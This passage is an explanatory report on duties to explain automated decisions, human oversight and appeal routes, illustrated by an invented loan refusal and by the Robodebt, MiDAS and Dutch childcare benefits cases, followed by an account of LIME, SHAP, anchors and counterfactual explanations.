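# Explaining and reviewing automated decisions: duties to give reasons, human oversight and routes of appeal

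## What do explanation, oversight and escalation mean for an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces, with or without a human step before it takes effect. Banks use such decisions to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and public agencies to determine who qualifies for a benefit. Some of the software learns statistical patterns from past cases, and some only applies rules that a programmer wrote. Lawmakers and regulators rely on three safeguards for the people concerned. Explanation means giving information about how a system works in general or why it produced a particular decision. Human oversight means assigning people to monitor the system and intervene when it may do harm. Escalation means passing a case to a person with the power to decide it.

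### One refused loan

Ilse Brandt, an invented applicant, asks her bank for €12,000 to buy a used car. The online form asks for her age, income, job and the amount she wants, but has no field for the permanent employment contract she has just signed. The bank adds her account history and the results of a search of public court records, which include an unpaid debt judgment against a different Ilse Brandt. From this information, the bank's software calculates a score, an estimated probability of 0.87 that she will repay. The bank lends only above 0.90. It refuses her within a minute, giving no reason beyond "our lending criteria", and she writes back to complain.

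Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe a case like this in three steps. The ideal rule is to lend to everyone who will repay (y = 1) and to no one who won't (y = 0). The bank can't observe y in advance, so it instead lends when p(x) > τ, where x is the applicant's true circumstances, p(x) is the real probability that someone in those circumstances repays, and τ is the threshold, 0.90 in Brandt's case. But the bank doesn't know p or x either. It has only a model's estimate, p̂, and whatever its files contain, x̃, so the software lends when p̂(x̃) > τ.

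A refusal can go wrong at any of these steps, and the bank has accepted some "errors" beforehand. If the model's estimates are accurate, 87 of every 100 applicants with Brandt's score would repay, and the bank refuses all 100. The system is working as intended, because the bank has chosen to turn away many good payers to avoid a few bad ones. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of τ as an ethical one. The court judgment, however, is a plain mistake, because x̃ differs from x. Suppose the model would score Brandt at 0.93 without the judgment. She would then get the loan.

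### Who decides, and who built the system

Brandt's refusal is a solely automated decision, meaning that no human took a meaningful part in it. To take a meaningful part, a person must have the authority, competence and information to change the decision, and must actually consider it. When a person formally decides with the help of a score or recommendation, the arrangement is usually called decision support. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described both arrangements in a 2019 draft of its guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. In the first, the model's output is the decision, and in the second, a person weighs the output together with other information and then acts. The distinction matters legally because the strictest duties apply to solely automated decisions.

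Human oversight is easier to set up on paper than in practice. Suppose a bank has a credit officer confirm each refusal, and the officer sees "0.87, refuse" and clicks to confirm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses this situation in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, and the EDPS advises deployers to presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations. Giving staff formal authority to override the system may not help much either. Poland's employment services let advisers override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

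Adding the officer also complicates Brandt's complaint, because a person can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one. To challenge the result, an applicant needs to know how the officer used the score as well as how the model arrived at it. Huang and Grote (2026) confine their analysis in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* to full automation for this reason.

The bank may not have built the model. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system under its authority. (Both definitions are in the European Commission's edition of *Article 3*.) If a software company sells the bank the scoring model, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both.

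The Act divides the safeguards between the software company and the bank, which is the deployer. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's edition, a high-risk system must come with the means for people to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The deployer must find those people. It must also provide explanations, which the affected person requests from it under *Article 86* in the same edition. Brandt therefore has to ask the bank, though the software company may know far more about the answer.

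### Why the score is hard to see into

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model itself. All three may keep Brandt from understanding her 0.87, and disclosure would remove only the secrecy.

If the bank is simply withholding its criteria, it can publish them, but it may have reasons not to. Freiesleben and colleagues note that decision makers have little incentive to give people evidence for challenging their decisions, and Huang and Grote add that a discovered error can damage trust in an institution or expose it to liability. The EDPS recounts that when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it and was presented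 with non-disclosure agreements.

Giving Brandt the source code would end the secrecy, but it wouldn't help her understand the decision if she can't read code. She would need a plain-language account or an expert on her side. Complexity is a harder problem because it prevents experts from understanding the decision too. The largest models have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, and publishing them all would not tell a specialist why one applicant fell short. The deployer can choose a simpler model, such as a decision tree, whose steps a person can follow. Or it can attach a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. The EDPS considers post-hoc methods useful in practice, but not a full replacement for a model that people can read directly.

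A model's complexity is a weaker excuse for not explaining its decisions than it may seem. One common form of post-hoc explanation, the counterfactual, states what about the person would have had to differ for the decision to change. Huang and Grote note that a computer can easily generate counterfactuals by varying the inputs and observing the output, without anyone having to understand how the model works internally.

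### Explaining the system and explaining the decision

An explanation of an automated decision can cover the system as a whole or one particular result. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, distinguish process-based explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and governed its system, from outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in a particular decision. The ICO put this guidance under review after a new data law passed in June 2025. The EDPS makes a slightly different distinction, between global explanations, which describe how a system generally behaves, and local ones, which describe why it reached one result.

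The bank could tell Brandt that it tested the model on past loans, that an independent team approved it, and that court judgments generally lower the score a great deal. All of this may be true and useful to a regulator, but Brandt would still not know about the other Ilse Brandt. To find out about her, she needs a sentence about her own file: "We recorded an unpaid judgment against you, and without it we would have approved the loan."

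Huang and Grote connect the two objects of explanation to two different purposes. Justifying the use of a model concerns everyone it will ever score. Developers and the organisations using the model bear the burden of proof, and experts produce the evidence, which is the model's overall track record. Challenging a decision concerns one person, usually a layperson, who has to find the error. Success at one doesn't settle the other, because a model can perform equally well across demographic groups and still discriminate against an individual, and it can harm a group as a whole without harming every member.

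### Recourse and contestation

Suppose the bank answers Brandt's complaint with a counterfactual explanation that it would have approved the loan if her income had been €300 a month higher. This supports recourse, which means accepting the present decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a better one next time. Contestation means arguing that the present decision is wrong and that the bank should reverse it. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, successful recourse changes both the decision and the applicant's real prospects of repaying, whereas successful contestation changes only the decision, so that it fits the existing facts.

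The bank's sentence about income may be true, but it would lead Brandt to try to earn more to make up for a stranger's debt. Many counterfactuals are true of any refusal, and someone has to choose which to report. For recourse, a counterfactual needs to cite features that a person can change, such as savings or outstanding loans. Contestation often depends on features that the person can't change and that the bank should not have used, such as race or gender, so Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes. They also observe that recourse assumes cooperation whereas contestation is adversarial, and an organisation that picks the counterfactuals can pick ones that are harmless to itself.

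Freiesleben and colleagues propose three grounds for challenging the refusal, each of which a decision maker should accept by its own standards.

- **Wrong data.** Brandt shows that the judgment isn't hers, and the model approves her once someone corrects the entry. The bank can resist only by doubting the model it relies on.
- **Overlooked evidence.** Her new contract bears on whether she will repay, and the model had no place for it. The refusal may have been right on the recorded features and wrong once the contract counts.
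- **Equally good models that disagree.** Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting point, and models that perform equally well overall can differ about one person. Suppose the data were accurate, and that of ten such models three would approve Brandt and seven refuse her. Whichever answer her features really warrant, at least three of the ten have it wrong. If the bank's model is in effect a random pick from that pool, the chance that it misjudged her is at least about 30 per cent.

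Some of these grounds are stronger than others. A corrected record can settle the matter, while disagreement among models shows that the refusal was partly luck but not that she would repay. Huang and Grote distinguish between the evidence needed to trigger a review and the stronger evidence needed to overturn the decision. The 30 per cent figure seems a strong reason to review the refusal but a weaker reason to grant the loan.

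### What overseers do

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk. In a bank, any of three quite different jobs could count as human oversight.

A credit officer could review every refusal before it goes out. This might spare Brandt the error altogether, but it would take an officer's time on each file. A small team could instead let decisions go out and monitor the overall pattern, with power to halt the system if, say, refusals double overnight. The team might catch a general breakdown, but one wrong court record would not show up in its charts. Or an auditor could check a sample of files each quarter. The EDPS accepts sampling where volumes are high, but warns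 that the review comes after the decision has taken effect and that people whose files are not sampled may never learn of an error.

An officer overrides a machine's output by replacing it with a different decision, which may be right or wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

### Three ways a case reaches a person

The system itself can escalate a case. The bank might program the software to send any score within 0.05 of the threshold to a credit officer, which would have included Brandt's 0.87. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert an operator, and hand over if necessary, when income records conflict with what a claimant declared. It cautions against assuming that such handovers will happen unless designers build in a mechanism for them. Even then, the software won't flag a false entry that looks ordinary.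 If the stranger's debt had lowered Brandt's score to 0.60, the rule would not have sent her case to a credit officer.

The affected person can start it too, as Brandt does with her complaint. For solely automated decisions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Huang and Grote quote, gives people in her position at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

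The remaining route begins with staff who suspect a fault. A credit officer who reads a third complaint in a month about an applicant being matched with somebody else's court record has reason to think that the name search is broken. The European Commission's edition of *Article 26* includes a legal form of this route. Deployers with reason to think that a high-risk system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Banks can meet the article's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. These duties do not yet apply to credit scoring or the other uses in the Act's Annex III, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page gives a starting date of 2 December 2027. Because the duties fall on the organisation, the officer still needs someone inside the bank to take the concern seriously.

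Explanation, oversight and escalation depend on one another. If Brandt's complaint reaches an officer whose screen shows only a score and a recommendation, the officer has little to check and will probably confirm the refusal. With the list of inputs, the officer can compare the date of birth on the judgment with hers. Until Brandt learns what the bank held against her, she can write little more than that she can repay the loan. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who get no reasons can't challenge a decision, and that deployers then risk operating without adequate scrutiny. But even a full explanation won't get her the loan if nobody in the office that gives it may change the result. And if the officer who corrects her file doesn't report the error to the people who monitor the whole system, the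 name search will keep attaching strangers' debts to other applicants.

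## Why are unexplained and unchecked decisions a governance risk?

A bank clerk who confuses two people called Ilse Brandt harms one applicant, but a faulty name search can harm everyone who shares a name with a debtor. The bank may take a long time to notice, because each applicant sees only one refusal and the bank never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

Discrimination can stay hidden in the same way. Brandt can't tell from her own letter whether the bank refuses foreigners more often than citizens. She would need the results for thousands of applicants, and only the bank has them. People who get no reasons may not complain, and managers may take the low number of complaints as a sign that the software works. When someone does discover a fault, the credit officer can blame the score, the software company can blame the bank's data, and nobody may be able to reconstruct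 what happened.

Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands had most of these problems when they looked for overpaid or fraudulently claimed benefits, and each wrongly accused at least 20,000 people.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry's final report, the Department of Human Services designed it to recover overpaid welfare going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The department relied heavily on income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, usually a year. The software spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

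Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other 13. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. Because she truthfully reported no income while on benefits, she appears to have hidden A$13,000. An expert witness to the inquiry, writing in The Conversation, called the practice completely flawed because it assumed that people on benefits earn steadily throughout the year. Students were especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

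According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023).

*Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, by Community Legal Centres Australia, describes letters that did not tell recipients why or how their alleged debts had arisen and, for certain periods, did not include a phone number. In effect, recipients had to disprove the department's guess. They had to check the tax office's data themselves and upload payslips and bank statements, which in some cases would have been several years old. The department sometimes refused to review a debt without those documents.

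Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* attributes the Robodebt scheme's failure to its sole reliance on data-matching, without human oversight. When the scheme's letters led to a flood of enquiries, the department hired short-term employees who lacked the expertise to answer them.

Some people challenged their debts and won. The first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but Community Legal Centres Australia note that the scheme continued. A ruling could cancel one person's debt while the department kept using the method on everyone else. Regulators also looked into the scheme but did not stop it, and the inquiry made damning comments about two of them, the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner (barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*).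 According to evidence reported by The New Daily, government officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

The Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. According to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government settled a class action the next year and decided to reduce to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. That settlement did not take into account what the inquiry later uncovered. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, as reported in SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well above the total it tried to collect. It also harmed recipients in ways beyond money, as some went without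 food and some died by suicide.

Establishing who was responsible took far longer than calculating a debt. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It then referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which took evidence from more than 40 witnesses.

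### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The US$47 million system decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and which recipients had committed fraud. By mid-2015 it had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). FOX 17 (2016) reported that some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

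The Detroit Free Press obtained records that point to a fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS often accused people of fraud without all the information needed to determine it. The system ran for nearly two years without active human oversight, so no one routinely opened the files where the missing information might have been obvious.

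Reviewers at the state agency later found that 93 per cent of a large set of fraud findings made by its computer system were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). In May 2017 the agency reported a much lower rate from a review of about 28,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. It had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had checked that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Multiplying 53,633 by 0.93 would therefore exaggerate the number of false accusations, but even the lower rate means that the agency had been wrong about nearly half of the accused people whose cases it checked.

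Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found in February 2016 that appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8 per cent of the time. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so this figure doesn't give the error rate for everyone accused. In 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, and many missed the deadline, so appeals that could have exposed the fault came late or not at all. A second audit, in April 2016, concluded that the agency also needed to explain its accusations better.

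The agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. Congressman Sander Levin then pressed it to re-examine every automated finding, not only its initial sample. In 2022 the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action by people it had falsely accused.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

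Dutch parents receive childcare allowance in advance, and the tax authority later calculates how much they were entitled to. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the poorest parents can recover up to 96 per cent of their childcare costs, so they also have the most to repay if the authority decides they were not entitled to the allowance.

In 2013 the authority began to score applications with a "risk classification model" trained on past correct and incorrect applications. The data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model combined several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, into a score between 0 and 1. Each month the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff for a manual check. Until October 2018, one indicator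 was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

Case workers reviewed the files that the model flagged as suspicious, but could not see which indicators had produced a high score. They had no way to know whether it came from an implausible number of childcare hours or from a foreign passport.

The model caused only part of the harm. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, found much to condemn even though the inquiry didn't cover risk profiles and blacklists. When officials suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, they stopped the allowances of all its parents before investigating any of them individually. If a parent had missed a signature or part of a personal contribution, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which officials called the "all or nothing" approach. If it judged that the parent had acted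 with malice or gross negligence, it refused an affordable repayment plan and demanded the full sum in 24 monthly instalments. Parents who couldn't pay risked losing their cars or homes.

Between 2012 and 2019 the authority applied the malice label to roughly 25,000 to 35,000 people. A random check later found the label unjustified in 94 per cent of cases by the standards of 2020, which shows how rarely the authority could defend a very damaging accusation. The figure doesn't prove that 94 per cent had done nothing wrong, because the check also counted cases in which officials had not properly recorded a reason or had never told the parents what it was.

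Parents who asked what was wrong with their paperwork often got no answer. Their formal objections went slowly through an office that wasn't independent of the original assessor, and the courts offered little relief. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's own lawyer, recommended judging each case on its merits and called the strict approach only "arguable". The authority chose the strict approach anyway and defended it in court. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, let it stand until October 2019, and for years officials cited its rulings as a reason they couldn't be more lenient.

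Other warnings were missed too. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, but ministers thought this was an isolated case. An internal adviser's memo had recommended compensation that March, but nobody passed it to the responsible minister. The authority also had a financial motive to persist, because it had received €25 million for extra checks on the condition that it recoup the sum each year by cutting incorrect payments.

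The discrimination took still longer to establish. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection regulator that it didn't use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Almost two years later the director of its benefits department admitted that its answers had been wrong or incomplete. According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights then compared outcomes for everyone who had received the allowance in 2014 and 2018. In 2014, the odds of being selected by the risk model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for people of Dutch descent. The ratio doesn't prove that the citizenship indicator caused the disparity, since other indicators may also have correlated with descent. But no parent could have made the comparison alone, and even the Institute waited about five months for the first set of data.

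Missing records mean that some questions will probably never be answered. The regulator couldn't determine whether officials had run the monthly searches by nationality that one of them requested in 2013, because an employee had deleted the queries. It also couldn't confirm from the files when the citizenship indicator came into use, because nobody had documented the model's training before March 2016.

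The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. By that summer, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward, and the government had promised at least €30,000 to each person it had wrongly accused. The regulator imposed a fine of €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021) and another of €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022). Parliament ordered a second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), because the first had not explained how this could have happened. Social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). One couple were still trying to get their children back when the second inquiry reported. Many others were still waiting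 for effective compensation (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024).

### Opacity without machine learning

Machine learning can make a decision extremely hard to trace. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) gives the example of HART, a police risk-assessment model with nearly 4.5 million decision points across hundreds of decision trees, too many for any human to search through for an explanation.

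Robodebt's central calculation, by contrast, was simple division, but it was opaque to recipients because the department didn't show it to them. The Dutch authority considered an even simpler rule. A February 2016 memo proposed automatically applying the malice label to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The parliamentary committee couldn't establish what became of the proposal, though Amnesty International says the threshold was in use.

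Even the Dutch risk model was less opaque than its reputation suggests. The regulator obtained scorecards that listed the indicators and the points for each. Someone with access to a scorecard could have told a case worker why a file had scored highly, and could have seen that citizenship was on the list. Amnesty International's term for the model, a black box, is still a fair description of what parents and case workers faced.

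As a remedy, Amnesty International recommends banning self-learning algorithms from public decisions with legal effects. Such a ban would have removed the risk model, but it would not have prevented the all-or-nothing rule, the group-wide stops or Robodebt.

### The double-standard objection

Human decisions are opaque too. An interviewer who turns down a candidate can't inspect the workings of her own brain, and she may have thought of her reasons afterwards. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of AI may be applying a double standard, because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We let people explain their decisions by their beliefs and aims, without asking how their neurons produced them. The paper argues that we should ask for a similar kind of explanation from software, not a full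 account of its internal structure.

The Dutch case gives this objection some support. The anti-fraud team that targeted childcare organisations had an odds ratio of 16.10 in 2014, nearly twice that of the risk model. In another episode, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led officials to investigate all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Replacing the model with those officials would not obviously have made the system fairer.

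*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that opaque decisions threaten a person's autonomy, whoever or whatever makes them. If Brandt doesn't know what lenders respond to, she can't plan her life around it, and this is as true of a secretive bank manager as of a model. On this view, demanding reasons is not a double standard, because the demand applies to both. The paper accepts that demanding full transparency would hold software to a higher standard than people. A hiring committee might tell a candidate that her references were unconvincing, and nobody expects it to explain what happened in its members' brains. Brandt, too, needs to know only what made the difference to her result.

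Another reply is that software makes errors on a different scale and repeats the same ones. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in a thousand will be refused by all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three buy the same model and give it the same data, they will refuse the same one in ten, and applying to another of the banks won't help. Inconsistent loan officers are unfair too, but an applicant wrongly refused by one can at least try another.

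This reply is strong, but it applies to people as well as software. People also make the same errors when they all follow the same rigid policy, as Dutch officials and judges did for years. In 2004 the Dutch cabinet declined to include a hardship clause in the benefits law, essentially because the office would have to process so many payments that it should operate like a machine. Automation makes such uniformity easy and removes the employee who might have stopped at an absurd case.

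### The accuracy-first objection

Alex John London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Where knowledge of causes is incomplete, London prefers to rely on careful tests of whether a system gets the right results. A patient with a suspected tumour may well prefer an opaque program that is right 95 times in 100 to a doctor who is right 85 times and can explain every step.

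London's argument is a good one for testing, but it does not excuse an organisation that neither explains its decisions nor measures their accuracy. The benefit systems would have failed an accuracy test. Michigan found out how often MiDAS was wrong only by reviewing cases after it had accused people. In Australia, comparing averaged income with actual payslips would have exposed the problem before the first letter went out.

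It also applies less well to decisions about debts and entitlements. A doctor can often learn later whether a diagnosis was right, but a bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Even a system with high average accuracy can give many people a wrong result. About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare allowance, so a system that was 99 per cent accurate would get about 5,830 of their cases wrong. Those families need a way to show that the decision about them was mistaken.

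Public bodies face a further demand because a parent can't switch tax authorities the way Brandt can switch banks, and the authority can seize the family car. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* treats transparency as a background right, because without it people would struggle to check that the state has respected their legal rights. A welfare debt is also a claim about what the law requires on particular facts, and a statistical likelihood that someone owes money doesn't establish it. The Dutch Ombudsman pointed out that the tax authority was legally obliged to give parents a second chance to provide documents, but this was little help to a parent who didn't know which document was missing.

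## What can a technical explanation show about a decision?

An official who refuses a parent's claim can look up which document was missing, but when a statistical model refuses it, even the staff who run the model may not know which facts made the difference. Four popular methods for finding out are LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations. Each gives a post-hoc explanation of one decision without needing to examine the model's inner workings. Software changes details in the applicant's file, runs the changed versions through the model and records what happens to the output.

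### How the four methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple formula that holds only for one person and others with similar data. For Ilse Brandt, the software would work as follows.

1. It makes several thousand altered copies of her file, some with more income, some with fewer debts.
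2. It runs each copy through the bank's model and records the score.
3. It weights each copy by how close it is to her real file.
4. It finds the weighted sum of a few features, such as income and court judgments, that best reproduces the scores.

The coefficients in that sum are the explanation. A large negative number beside "court judgment" means a judgment lowers the score for files like hers. Formally, LIME picks the formula g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). f is the bank's model, L is the squared error between the two sets of scores, π gives the closeness weights, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the formula short.

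LIME can reveal when a model gets good results by relying on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort messages from online discussion groups about atheism and Christianity, and it classified 94 per cent of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group. A developer who saw only the accuracy figure would have trusted a classifier that was likely to fail on text from other sources.

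SHAP, introduced in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It divides the gap between the applicant's result and the average result among her features.

Suppose Brandt tries a second lender, whose model uses only income and recorded debt to produce a probability of approval. The average over all applicants is 0.60. If the software fixes her income and averages over other people's debts, the result is 0.40. If it fixes only her debt, the result is 0.50. With both fixed, it is her actual result, 0.20. Income therefore accounts for 0.20 of the drop if the software fixes it first and 0.30 if it fixes it second, so SHAP averages over the two orders.

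| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The contributions add up to her result: 0.60 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.20. For a model with M features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

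where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the average output with the features in S fixed at the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so in practice software estimates the values.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more. These are good conditions for a fair division, but an applicant is likely to ask how a different income or debt would have changed her score, and the contributions don't show that. Brandt might read the −0.25 for income as meaning that she would have scored 0.45 with a typical income, but averaging over other people's incomes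 while keeping her debt gives 0.50. The −0.25 is a mean of two different effects and doesn't predict the result of any single change. The −0.15 for debt would also be the same if the debt belonged to another Ilse Brandt and had been attributed to her by mistake.

An anchor is a rule that is almost enough by itself to determine the decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explained a model trained on loans from the website Lending Club. In one rule, a credit score of 649 or below led to a prediction of "bad loan", almost regardless of what else was in the file. The software builds a rule by adding one condition at a time. At each step it tests candidate rules on altered files that meet their conditions and keeps the one that best preserves the original prediction. It stops when the rule's precision, the share of matching files that get the same prediction, is high enough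 (95 per cent in the paper). A rule's coverage is the share of all files it applies to, and higher coverage is better.

Anchors have an advantage over LIME because an applicant can see whether the rule covers her, whereas a LIME formula comes without any indication of how much her file could change before the formula stopped holding. An anchor can also be strong evidence against a model. In a model of reoffending, one anchor for the prediction "re-arrested" included being male and being black.

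Counterfactual explanations became a standard method after Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The software looks for the smallest change to the file that would reverse the decision. Someone has to choose a common scale for comparing changes in income, age and court judgments. If the scale treats deleting a judgment as a large change and a €300 change in income as a small one, Brandt learns about her income but not the judgment. Most programs also use an approximate search that stops at a nearby file with a different result, without proving that no nearer one exists.

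### What an applicant can conclude

People usually want an explanation for a practical purpose. Brandt wants to know what would happen if she earned more next year, when her savings and age will also have changed slightly. She is using an explanation of one file to predict how the model treats other files.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out when an explanation of one applicant's score can support sound inferences about other people. They begin with every model that fits what the applicant already knows, for example every possible decision tree. Her score rules out some of these, leaving a set A. The explanation may rule out more, leaving a smaller set B. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other files, there is a nonzero probability that the models in B can't produce all the combinations of scores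 that the models in A can. Otherwise, it adds nothing to what she could already infer about other people from her score.

This is a very weak requirement, because it is enough to learn something about a tiny region around the applicant. The common methods still fail to meet it when the model may be arbitrarily complex.

| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients (the effect of tiny changes, closely related to LIME) | Smooth functions in general | Functions with a limited slope that changes only slowly |
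| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known limit on depth |
| Anchors with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees with a known limit on depth |
| Anchors without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactuals that are merely nearby | Trees of any depth, smooth functions | Trees with a known limit on depth |
| Counterfactuals that are provably the closest | – | Trees of any depth, smooth functions |

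A complex model's outputs at a few points can be unrelated to its outputs everywhere else. SHAP values for Brandt depend only on the model's average output and on its output for files that share at least one value with hers. Someone building a decision tree of unlimited depth can put each sampled applicant in a separate tiny region, give them any score, and then adjust the scores elsewhere so that Brandt's SHAP values don't change.

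Limiting a decision tree's depth removes this freedom. A tree with at most three yes-or-no questions on any path has at most eight endpoints, so it can give at most eight different scores. Once eight people have received different scores, no score is left to adjust, and the explanation starts to constrain how the model treats everyone else. Similarly, if a smooth function's slope can change only slowly, the slope at one point limits what it can be at nearby points.

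Günther and colleagues proved that the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, though the proof does not cover overlapping anchors. This seems to undermine any attempt by a campaign group to infer a lender's policy from the reasons given in, say, a thousand refusal letters.

The standard is strict, however, because it counts only what a person can rule out with certainty. A thousand letters that all cite court judgments might still make one policy far more probable than another, but the paper leaves inferences of that kind to future research. It also covers only data in tables, such as loan applications, and not text. Every real model has finite complexity, but the applicant doesn't know the limit unless the lender tells her. The lender could say that the model is a tree of depth five, or that the promised approval would still hold after any change of up to €100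 in her other figures.

Günther and colleagues don't conclude that post-hoc explanations are useless. A developer looking for bugs can check a hint, as with the word "Posting", and lose little time if it is misleading, but Brandt may spend a year acting on a misleading explanation.

### Disagreement and manipulation

Two explanation methods may attribute the same refusal to different causes. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, and 84 per cent of them reported encountering such disagreements in their daily work. This figure does not measure how often explanations conflict.

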